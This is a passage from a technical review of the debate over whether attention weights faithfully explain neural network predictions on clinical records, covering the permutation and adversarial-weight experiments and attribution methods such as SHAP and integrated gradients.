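Diabetes was an exception. When the network classed a patient as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only weights fairly close to the originals. Jain and Wallace suspect the reason is that a few words are near-certain signs of the disease. The logit depends on a weighted average of the words' values, so if only one word has a high value, such as "insulin", the average can be high only when that word gets much of the weight.

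The weights did matter to the prediction for these patients, even though the diabetic class has the lower rank correlation in the table (τ of 0.38, against 0.47). A low τ is therefore a poor guide to whether a prediction depends on its weights. The exception also comes from an unusually easy task, because a diabetic patient's summary will usually mention diabetes, whereas a forecast of death or readmission can seldom rely on one decisive word.

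The adversarial search also had few constraints. A 2,000-word summary has 2,000 weights, which only have to be non-negative, sum to 1 and leave the prediction, a single number, nearly unchanged. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found it unsurprising that many sets of weights meet those conditions, and added that nobody would rely on weights that the model never produces. They objected to attention as an auditing tool for a different reason, which is that they could train models to keep weight off inputs that the models still used.

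### The replication on clinical notes

Most of the 2019 tasks were unrelated to medicine, and the two that used patient records were about conditions already described in the text. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the experiments on five tasks from two collections of records.

Three tasks used notes from intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III: predicting readmission within 30 days, predicting death within a year, and identifying which of 25 conditions, such as pneumonia or shock, applied to the stay. The other collection covered 7,174 patients who had hip or knee replacements at Massachusetts General Hospital. In separate tasks for hip and knee patients, the networks predicted whether complications would lead to readmission within 30 days. The texts were long, averaging about 2,600 tokens for the surgical patients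 and up to 3,900 for the others.

Jain and colleagues used three encoders: the recurrent and projection encoders from the earlier study, and a convolutional one, which combines each word with its near neighbours. They reported these values of τ between attention and gradients, with patients without the outcome first:

| Task | Recurrent encoder | Projection encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
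| Death within a year | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Knee complications | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.65 / 0.60 |
| Hip complications | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.55 |
| 25 conditions, overall | 0.24 | 0.89 |

The recurrent results range from 0.24 to 0.49 and the projection results from 0.55 to 0.89. The earlier finding therefore held on real forecasting tasks, and on some of them the agreement was weaker than for diabetes and anaemia.

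When Jain and colleagues shuffled the attention weights or searched for adversarial ones, the predictions stayed the same in a large majority of cases. In one patient's notes, the adversarial weights moved the output only from 0.694 to 0.699. This result held for all three encoders, including the projection encoder, whose weights agreed well with the gradients. Jain and colleagues concluded that nobody can say a model made its prediction because it gave weight to particular words.

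The replication also included an experiment that the first paper lacked. Jain and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the words in the notes, ignoring their order. It gives each word $w$ a coefficient $\beta_w$, the amount by which the word raises or lowers the log-odds of the outcome. They took the size of each coefficient, ignored its sign, and passed the results through a softmax to get a new weight for the word $w_t$ at position $t$:

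$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(|\beta_{w_t}|)}{\sum_i \exp(|\beta_{w_i}|)}$$

The score for "pneumonia" is then the same in every patient's notes, whatever the surrounding sentence. Jain and colleagues swapped these log-odds weights into a trained network at prediction time, and also trained new networks that used them from the start. The table gives the AUC of each version.

| Task | Logistic regression | Recurrent, no attention | Recurrent, learned weights | Log-odds weights swapped in | Log-odds weights from the start |
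|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 25 conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Attention raised the recurrent network's AUC by 0.08 to 0.13 by making up for the network's trouble with long notes. But the network with learned weights did not beat logistic regression, a much older method without attention, by more than 0.01 on any task. Logistic regression also gives every word a signed coefficient, so a hospital would have lost almost nothing on these tasks by using it and reading the coefficients.

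Networks trained with log-odds weights from the start had an AUC at most 0.01 lower than networks with learned weights. Swapping log-odds weights into a network already trained with learned weights lowered AUC by up to 0.03 on four tasks and 0.05 on the 25 conditions. The losses look larger on the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how many alarms are correct. For death, this area was 0.47 with learned weights, 0.41 after the swap and 0.42 with log-odds weights from the start. The small gains for knee patients are weak evidence, because only 48 of the 630 patients in that test set had a complication.

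The log-odds weights often differed considerably from the learned ones, so the two versions of a network would highlight different words at similar accuracy. The swap is the more informative half of the experiment because it changes only the attention weights. Two networks trained separately may use different evidence, so each set of highlights could be accurate for its own network. But the swap results in the table are averages over a test set, and a similar AUC doesn't mean that every patient's predicted risk stayed the same. The permutation and adversarial results are better evidence for individual patients.

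### Why the encoder matters

In both studies, attention agreed with gradients much better when each hidden state came from a single word. Jain and Wallace attribute the difference to recurrent encoders, which can mix information from the whole text into each hidden state.

The gradients themselves show the difference. Write $x_t$ for the input at word $t$ and $g_t$ for the size of its gradient, with the attention weights fixed. For a projection encoder and the linear output layer,

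$$g_t = p(1-p)\,\alpha_t\,\left|\theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\right|$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every word and doesn't affect the ranking. The word's own attention weight multiplies the rest, so some agreement between attention and gradients comes from the arithmetic. In a recurrent encoder, word $t$ can influence every hidden state, and the gradient becomes a sum over all positions:

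$$g_t = p(1-p)\,\left|\sum_{s=1}^{T} \alpha_s\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}\right|$$

When an encoder mixes information across words, a word with almost no attention weight can have a large gradient, because its information reaches the output through other words' hidden states. The high correlations for projection encoders are therefore partly a result of how the measure works. The measure doesn't fully explain them, though, because Jain and Wallace found that leave-one-out scores, which let the weights readjust after each deletion, also agreed better with attention under the projection encoder, by about 0.375 on average.

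Mixing also explains why a recurrent network's predictions can change little when its attention weights are changed. The table below shows the patient from the first worked example with the weights of the valve disease and the anticoagulant swapped. In the "separate" column, each hidden state reflects only its own event, as before. In the "mixed" column, which uses invented numbers, the encoder has spread the information about the valve disease over all three hidden states.

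| Event | Learned weight | Swapped weight | Value, separate | Value, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin excision | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Heart valve disease | 0.245 | 0.665 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Anticoagulant | 0.665 | 0.245 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Risk with learned weights | | | 67% | 67% |
| Risk with swapped weights | | | 88% | 68% |

The swap raises the risk by 21 percentage points when the hidden states are separate, but by only one point when they are mixed, because the weighted average of three similar numbers hardly depends on the weights. In the mixed case, the highlight would move from the anticoagulant to the valve disease while the prediction barely changed.

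Recurrent networks do produce hidden states of this kind. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how closely the hidden states in a text align, on a scale where 1 means they all point in the same direction. Their recurrent network scored 0.61 on the diabetes task and 0.46 on the anaemia task, compared with 0.02 for random vectors of the same size.

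They then added a penalty for similar hidden states during training. The scores fell to 0.08 and 0.09, while accuracy fell from 92.3% to 92.0% for diabetes and rose from 88.5% to 90.1% for anaemia. Shuffling the weights now changed the output substantially across their datasets, whereas it had made little difference to the ordinary network in several of them. The correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.65 to 0.76 for diabetes and from 0.63 to 0.72 for anaemia. Changing the hidden states changed the behaviour of the weights, which is much better evidence for the mixing explanation than a comparison between two unrelated encoders.

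Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which compares the sizes of the numbers, because they thought that words at the bottom of the rankings made Kendall's τ misleading. Their 0.65 for the ordinary diabetes network is therefore not directly comparable with the τ values of 0.38 and 0.47 in the earlier study. For normally distributed data, a Pearson correlation of 0.65 corresponds to a τ of about 0.45, so the higher figure doesn't show that the earlier study was too critical of attention. This conversion is rough because attention weights are far from normally distributed.

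Mixing can't fully explain this, since in the clinical replication most predictions made with the projection encoder also stayed much the same when the weights were replaced. The rarity of the outcomes may be part of the reason. In the readmission, death and surgery tasks, between 85% and 92% of the test patients didn't have the outcome. If nearly every word in a patient's notes counts slightly against the outcome, any weighted average of those words gives a low risk. Replacing the weights then makes little difference to the prediction, and highlighting any of those words would be about equally justified.

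How far the 2019 results apply to a clinical model depends on its encoder. RETAIN keeps each visit's codes separate, as a projection encoder does with words. Neither study tested RETAIN's design, and its formula for each code's contribution uses more than the attention weights. The results apply more directly to the many clinical models that place attention over recurrent hidden states. Like recurrent encoders, transformers mix information across positions, but neither study included one.

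### How later clinical papers use the argument

Attention weights are still read in the way that Jain and Wallace criticized. *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer*, from 2025, describes a patient whose risk of dying within 29 months was 86%, according to the model. The paper attributes this score mainly to the patient's other illnesses and treatments, including a heart attack and a leaking heart valve, because the sentences that mention them had attention weights of 0.081 and 0.069. Those weights can explain the score only if the score depends on them, and the permutation test checks that assumption.

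Reviews from 2026 usually mention the objection but don't always apply it. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* calls the reliability of attention weights "debated", but a sentence or two later says that attention highlights the scans, laboratory trends and chemotherapy cycles "driving a prediction". *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* gives the most accurate account. It reports the weak correlation between attention weights and gradients, the adversarial weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply. But the same passage introduces attention as a way to identify the positions that contribute most to a prediction.

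In their anaesthesiology review, Wang and colleagues get the main lesson right but misdescribe the experiment. They write that entirely different attention configurations "can achieve identical predictive performance". Jain and Wallace showed that one network's output for one text can stay within 0.01 of its original value when the weights change, but they didn't measure performance under these adversarial weights. The log-odds experiment did compare performance, and the results were similar, not identical.

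Wang and colleagues then credit attention with "genuine interpretability" for physiological data. Their main example is a model of anaesthetic depth whose weights on slow and fast brain waves match what neurophysiologists know about anaesthesia. This match makes the weights plausible, but it does not show whether the model's output depended on them, which was the point of the paper they had just cited.

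*From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) also overextends the result, but in a different way. It cites Jain and Wallace for the statement that attention weights don't reliably explain decisions, and presents this as a new problem with foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then adapt to many tasks. Jain and Wallace's evidence comes from small networks trained for single tasks in 2019. The conclusion may well hold for large transformers, but showing that requires evidence from transformers. Neither this review nor the anaesthesiology one cites the replication on clinical notes, although that is the study with actual clinical predictions.

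Newer experiments have produced mixed results. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, a 2026 study of gene activity in blood, found that perturbing genes with higher attention weights tended to change the model's output less, with correlations as low as −0.57. That is worse than the weak positive agreement found in 2019, though the dataset was modest in size and the model didn't process patient histories.

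Results on clinical time series are more favorable to attention. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) compares explanation methods on tasks such as predicting death and length of stay, and concludes that attention is an efficient and effective tool "when leveraged properly". Some developers now cite Jain and Wallace and then test their own models' attention weights. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a model for irregular time series, does this by setting selected weights to zero and measuring the change in error.

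## The view that attention can explain when it passes certain tests

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter recommended that researchers test a particular model's weights instead of accepting or rejecting attention in general. They accepted Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agrees poorly with gradients, and disputed only what the counterfactual weights show. They concluded that attention may explain predictions on one task and not on another, and offered four tests to tell when it does.

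### Two objections to counterfactual weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", in reply to Jain and Wallace's demand that a prediction have only one good explanation. Some records clearly allow more than one explanation. If a discharge summary mentions both insulin and a diagnosis of diabetes, either would be enough to class the patient as diabetic, and a display that highlighted only one would not be false.

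This reply is a weaker defense of clinical highlights than it seems, because Wiegreffe and Pinter apply it to explanations that only have to be plausible. They accept that Jain and Wallace's requirement is well defined for explanations that have to show how the output depends on the inputs. If a model can reach the same prediction with very different weights, its weights don't show how it used the inputs.

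Their other objection is that attention weights come from a component that is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace removed that component and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained network would produce those weights. This is a good reason not to treat the adversarial weights as a rival explanation, but a weaker reason to dismiss the experiment. If a patient's predicted risk stays the same whatever the weights are, the prediction did not depend much on them, whether or not a network could have learned the substitutes.

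In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) use an account of causation from the philosophy of science in which a causal claim requires a surgical intervention, meaning one that changes a single variable and leaves the others alone. They conclude that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations, though they may support other kinds. This is also a problem for defenders of highlights, who cannot say what a single weight caused if the weights cannot be separated from the rest of the network.

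### Four tests on discharge summaries

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their tests on recurrent networks, using the diabetes and anaemia tasks from MIMIC-III as well as film reviews and news. They scored the networks by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the network detects.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a network whose attention weights were all equal. If it predicts as well as the ordinary network, the learned weights add nothing to accuracy and there's little reason to display them. With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, the two largest losses among the six tasks. It fell by less than 0.01 on the two news tasks, which they dropped as useless for the debate.

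A large loss shows that the learned weights help across a test set, but not which words they help with. A small loss does not show that a network with learned weights ignores them, because a network trained with equal weights can learn to compensate. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested equal weights on film reviews. Accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points when the network trained with equal weights, but by 6.3 points when the researchers imposed them on a network that was already trained. The already trained network therefore depended on its learned weights, even though a network trained without them did almost as well. Al Olaimat and Bozdag's Alzheimer's model also predicted about as well when they trained it without attention weights, but this does not show whether the original model depended on them.

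Training starts from random values, so two networks with the same design and data can end up with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks from different starting values to measure this normal variation. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights looked less remarkable. That weakens Jain and Wallace's result, but it also casts doubt on the highlights for most patients, since 80% of the test patients had no diabetes code.

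Stable weights are not enough to show that attention explains a prediction either. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) examines a detector of fake speech whose average attention over 13 network layers barely changed when the researchers resampled the test recordings. They then removed the layers one at a time to test whether the most heavily weighted ones mattered most. For replayed recordings, layers with more weight tended to matter more, with a correlation of 0.62. For synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28, which with only 13 layers is no evidence of a relation in either direction.

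**Weights as guides for a simpler model.** Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from the trained recurrent network and fixed them in a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights mark informative words, the simple network should perform better with them. The table shows its F1 with four sets of weights, including the adversarial weights from the last of the four tests.

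| Weights in the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Taken from the adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The simple network performed better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself, and almost as well as the full recurrent network. The recurrent network's weights are therefore probably not arbitrary. But this result only shows that they are useful to a different model. Faithfulness concerns whether the recurrent network's own predictions depended on the highlighted words, which the result does not show.

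The borrowed weights could also help because the recurrent network processes the whole summary before computing them, so the weights themselves can encode its conclusion. If that network favoured one common word in the summaries of diabetic patients and another in the rest, the simple network could learn to tell the patients apart from two words that have nothing to do with diabetes. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, describes a related effect called a combinatorial shortcut, which leads attention to settle on uninformative words.

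**A whole adversarial model.** To meet their own objection about detached weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network $a$ to make the same predictions as the original network $b$ with different attention. Training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

For a yes-or-no prediction, the total variation distance (TVD) is the gap between the two predicted probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new weights are from the old ones, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. The results below use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), whose maximum is about 0.69.

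| Task | λ | F1 | Average gap in predicted probability | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Anaemia | 0 | 0.936 | 0.008 | 0.056 |
| Anaemia | 0.0005 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Anaemia | 0.001 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 0.576 |
| Anaemia | 0.002 | 0.895 | 0.068 | 0.666 |

A JSD of 0.409 is equivalent to moving 59% of the attention to words that previously had none. The diabetes network's weights could change that much while its predictions moved by 1.5 percentage points on average and its F1 stayed the same. When training pushed the weights further apart, accuracy fell. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate. They also wrote that their own result should make people cautious about seeking one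 true, faithful interpretation from attention. The weights were much harder to move for patients with diabetes than for those without, which the averages do not show.

One test is to search for a second network that makes nearly the same predictions as the first but highlights different events. If the search fails, the predictions and the attention weights are closely tied, at least in networks of that design. If it succeeds, the original highlights could still be right, since the second network may use the record differently and each network's highlights could accurately reflect how it makes its own predictions.

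Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the adversarial weights to the simple network, and took the poor diabetes score of 0.503 as evidence that ordinary training finds something that adversarial training loses. However, those weights came from the network with $\lambda = 0.001$, which had already lost accuracy, so the network with $\lambda = 0.0002$ would have made a fairer comparison. For anaemia, the adversarial weights were as useful as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this partly to the mix of patients and partly to the weights having moved less than on other tasks. But a JSD of 0.576 still corresponds to moving 83% of the attention. A hospital therefore could not use these tests to choose between two anaemia networks that highlight mostly different words but are equally accurate and have weights that are equally useful to the simple network.

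### Weights can matter and still rank events wrongly

All four tests leave the patient's record unchanged. They show whether the weights as a whole affect accuracy, how much the weights vary, and whether other weights would work equally well. But a clinician looking at a display needs to know whether the top event mattered more to this prediction than the events below it, which is a narrower question.

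The first worked example shows that attention weights can affect a prediction without showing which event raised the risk. Setting the patient's weights equal would raise the predicted risk from 67% to 76%, and swapping the weights of the anticoagulant and the valve disease raised it to 88%. Yet a display that ranks events by weight puts the anticoagulant first, above the valve disease that raised the risk.

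Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, concede that a large weight on a vector that mixes several words doesn't mean that only the word at that position was important. They also warn against a single answer for all tasks and encourage researchers to run the tests on their own. This takes little compute for small networks. The whole 2019 study took about 250 training runs of ten minutes to two hours each, nearly all on one graphics processor. But the tests have no pass mark, so a hospital would have to decide for itself how large a loss under equal weights is enough. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept one film-review task in the study that lost 0.009 in F1, which they judged borderline.

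### Making hidden states less alike

If the weights of ordinary networks don't deserve much trust, one response is to build networks whose weights deserve more. Mohankumar and colleagues tried to do this by making the hidden states less alike. One of their methods is the training penalty described earlier, which is proportional to the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them. The other is stricter. At each word, the network computes a provisional hidden state $\hat{h}_t$ and subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the sum $s_t$ of the earlier hidden states:

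$$h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t \cdot s_t}{s_t \cdot s_t}\, s_t$$

The result is at right angles to $s_t$, so each new hidden state has to add a direction of its own.

The strict version was more accurate than the ordinary network on anaemia (90.2% against 88.5%) but less accurate on diabetes (87.1% against 92.3%). A network that processes each word without context reached 85.4% on diabetes, so the constraint removed about three quarters of the accuracy gained from context. The penalty lowered accuracy on diabetes by only 0.3 points and, on this evidence, is the better choice for clinical text.

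Several checks suggest that the penalty made the attention weights more faithful. Mohankumar and colleagues deleted hidden states in order of attention until the network's prediction changed. In several datasets, they had to delete a large share of the states to change the ordinary network's prediction, but far fewer to change that of either modified network. With the penalty, the correlation between attention and integrated gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.69 for diabetes and from 0.43 to 0.66 for anaemia.

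They also trained a separate selector to pick a small set of words from which each network could still predict accurately, and added up the attention on those words. For diabetes, attention on the selected words rose from 74% to 83%, even though the selection shrank from 46% to 35% of the text. For anaemia, attention on the selected words rose from 61% to 74%, but the selection also grew, from 19% to 24% of the text, so the attention per selected word hardly changed.

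Making hidden states distinct does not ensure that each one represents its own event. The state at "anticoagulant" could differ from the others and still mostly contain information about the valve disease recorded before it. Bibal and colleagues describe a more direct remedy by Tutek and Šnajder, who trained networks to keep each hidden state close to its own word and obtained more faithful explanations.

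Raters also preferred the penalised network's attention maps, choosing them for 72% of restaurant and business reviews, for example. But the raters were computer science graduates, and none of the texts they judged was clinical. They found the maps more plausible, but this does not show that the maps were more faithful.

*CAMAL* (2026) trains an image model's attention to match outlines of the regions known to be relevant. When the researchers removed or inserted pixels in order of attention, the model's confidence changed more than it did with earlier methods. Clinical forecasting has no equivalent of those outlines. If doctors marked the events they considered important, training would push the highlights towards what they expected, and developers would still need a removal test to find out whether the predictions depended on the highlighted events.

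### Does the answer depend on the task?

Vashishth and colleagues thought the contradictory findings came from different kinds of task. When the input is a single text, the attention layer computes each word's score from that word's hidden state and a vector that is the same for every text. They compared this to a gate that lets more or less of each hidden state through, and concluded that such weights don't reflect the reasons for a prediction. When the input is two texts, such as a passage and a question about it, the scores for one text also depend on the other, and Vashishth and colleagues considered those weights explanatory.

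In their experiments, training with equal attention weights lowered accuracy by at most 1.0 point on four single-text tasks with the standard attention layer. But accuracy fell by 41.8 and 26.6 points on two tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. In translation, one BLEU score fell from 31.3 to 20.9.

The drops in accuracy on the sentence tasks are weaker evidence than their size suggests. In those networks, only the first sentence's hidden states go into the weighted average, so the second sentence can affect the answer only through the attention weights. Making the weights equal removed that effect entirely, and accuracy fell to about 34%, roughly what guessing among three answers would give. This shows that the networks needed the weights to use the second sentence, but it doesn't show that the most heavily weighted words were the most important.

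Attention can strongly affect a prediction made from a single record, so it is too sweeping to put most clinical highlights in the unfavourable group, as this account implies. A gate that admits "insulin" and holds back everything else has a great effect on the output, whatever it is called. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones also reduced performance more in Wiegreffe and Pinter's diabetes network than in any of their film or news networks, even though the diabetes network also took a single text as input.

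A smaller study with human judges is more relevant to clinical displays. Vashishth and colleagues showed annotators the three most heavily weighted words in each of 200 film reviews, with the weights shuffled in half of the reviews. The learned weights usually looked sensible. But shuffling the weights reduced the network's accuracy from 91% to 84% on reviews, compared with a drop from 98% to 24% on a question-answering task. In one review that praised a film and regretted that it wasn't available on home video, the top three words were "great", "too" and "bad". The weights highlighted words that express opinions, but didn't distinguish the opinion that decided the answer. A clinical display could likewise highlight events that are generally relevant to heart failure, whether or not they drove this patient's score.

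Transformers were an exception, because shuffling their internal attention weights substantially reduced performance on all three kinds of task, including those with a single text. This shows that the weights matter to the computation, but they mostly pass information between positions inside the encoder and don't rank events by their effect on the output.

### Sparse weights

Softmax gives every event some weight, so a display has to cut the list off somewhere. An alternative called sparsemax chooses the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the raw scores, and often sets many weights to exactly zero. For the scores 0, 1 and 2 in the first worked example, sparsemax gives weights of 0, 0 and 1. The display is simpler but leaves out the valve disease.

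Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether such weights identify the important inputs. They used film reviews and news, not clinical data, and compared attention with gradients for the words and for the hidden states. The table gives their correlations (Kendall's τ) for recurrent networks.

| Task | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax |
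|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Short film reviews | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Sparse attention identified the important hidden states almost perfectly, but it agreed only modestly with the important words because each hidden state drew on much of the text. The long film reviews scored 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax on a scale where 0 means one word determines a hidden state and 1 means all words influence it equally. So even a word with zero weight can affect the prediction.

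Meister and colleagues go further and suggest that sparsity may make attention less faithful, but their evidence is mixed. As attention became sparser, its agreement with the words fell for long film reviews but rose for short ones. They also write that influence spread over more words, yet they report negative correlations between sparsity and spread, which by their own definitions means it spread over fewer. Their safer conclusion is that nobody should assume sparse weights are easier to interpret correctly.

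Later work makes the attention inside transformers sparse, which could reduce the mixing itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains a trained language model so that far fewer positions exchange information, while its performance on the original training objective stays the same. The computation for a task then uses few connections, which researchers can trace more easily. The paper warns against treating these connections as complete explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, credits such training with making attention patterns interpretable, but notes that it requires fine-tuning a trained model. A hospital could not use this method without changing its existing model.

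### Reassessments since 2024

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate. Some defenders have since stopped relying on the raw weights. If a record has 475 events, each with a hidden state of 128 numbers, there are at least 346 independent ways to change the weights without changing the weighted average of the hidden states, so part of any long list of weights may have no effect on the output. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) isolate the part of a transformer's attention that can affect the output, and report that it has a causal role in predicting the output on language tasks that require context. Clinical displays normally show the raw weights, so this result supports them only if developers isolate that part too.

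Magister and Liò (2026), in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, say that attention's value as an explanation is still contested. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, conclude that attention gives a partial but valuable signal when researchers check it by intervening on the model. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) with arguing that such interventions are necessary, which is more than that paper claimed. Much of the evidence they review comes from removing attention heads, the parallel sets of weights in a transformer layer. In those experiments, the heads with the largest average weights were not necessarily the most important, and removing some of them barely reduced performance.

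## The view that other measures should replace attention weights

Researchers usually judge attention weights by comparing them with another measure of importance, such as gradients. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) asks why anyone who trusts those measures enough to judge attention by them wouldn't use them instead.

Bastings and Filippova (2020) observed that papers on attention were mostly meant to find the inputs that mattered most to a prediction. The papers seldom named the intended user, but it seemed to be a model developer, who needs a faithful explanation more than a plausible one. Attribution methods meet that need directly by scoring each input by its influence on one prediction. They typically cover the whole calculation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle, where the encoder may already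 have mixed the inputs. Attention is not much more convenient, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network.

Bastings and Filippova consider it "impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention as explanation" for this goal and this user. That goes too far, because attention would still be the better choice if the alternatives turned out to be less accurate in practice, and Bastings and Filippova concede that some attribution methods are unreliable. They also allow that attention could suit other users and goals. But a hospital that presents highlights to clinicians as the reason for a prediction is making a claim about the model, and the paper's argument applies to that claim whoever reads it.

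Most attribution methods compare the patient's record with a reference, such as the same record without one event. A black image is a natural reference for a photograph, but a patient record has no obvious equivalent. This causes many of the problems these methods can have.

### Deleting one event at a time

The simplest method is the leave-one-out score that Jain and Wallace compared with attention:

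$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, usually the logit, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the record without event $i$. A record with 475 events needs 476 runs.

The method assumes that the model's output for the shortened record is meaningful. Bastings and Filippova warn that the shortened input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because important evidence is gone. This can easily happen with patient records. If the software deletes the token for a laboratory test but keeps the one for its result, the model receives a "ninth decile" without the test it refers to.

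When the input is a grid of measurements, removing an event leaves a cell that has to be filled somehow. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) either delete the event, replace it with the variable's median in the training data, or replace it with the patient's own nearest measurement in time. Suppose a patient's creatinine was 3.8 yesterday and is 4.0 today, and the median is 1.0. Replacing today's value with the median measures the effect of having failing kidneys, while replacing it with yesterday's value measures the effect of a slight rise. The first score could be large and the second close to zero, and both would be correct.

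Deletion also fails when two events carry the same information. In a record with both insulin and a diagnosis of diabetes, for example, either event can score zero when deleted alone because the other is enough for the prediction. Deleting events in pairs would solve this case, but 475 events form 112,575 pairs to test.

### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with overlap by measuring an event's effect in every possible context. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on them:

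$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The formula is equivalent to adding the features one by one in every possible order and averaging the change in output when feature $i$ is added. In the diabetes example, insulin is added before the diagnosis in half of the orders and after it in the other half, so each event gets half of the effect.

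Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its average output. A missing feature scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every context, that feature's score doesn't fall.

The reference in this method is a population of patients, because $f(S)$ averages over the values that the unknown features might have had. Lundberg and Lee often simplify this average by assuming that the features are independent. The software may then give a dialysis patient someone else's normal creatinine and run the model on a patient who could hardly exist. Without that assumption, the average uses only values that fit the known features, but then a feature that the model ignores can get a score. If most patients on one ward are on ventilators,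 the ward helps predict ventilation, so it can score highly even in a model that uses only ventilation.

A list of dated events raises a further difficulty, because another patient's record has no counterpart to this patient's third diagnosis. A record of 475 events also has about $10^{143}$ subsets, which is too many to evaluate, so the software has to estimate the values from a sample.

### Integrated gradients

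A gradient takes much less computation, but it measures only the effect of a small change to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output. Similarly, a patient's creatinine might be so high that a further rise would not change the predicted risk. Its gradient would then be zero, even though the high creatinine may be the main reason for the prediction.

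Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + a(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, da$$

Each event in a patient record is a vector, so the software computes this for every coordinate and adds the results. Usually, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so developers can quickly check the calculation.

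Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by setting requirements that any attribution should satisfy. They did this because no experiment they could think of could separate faults in the method from faults in the model or in the altered data. One requirement is that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs should get identical attributions. Attention weights fail this requirement because two networks can compute the same outputs with different attention weights.

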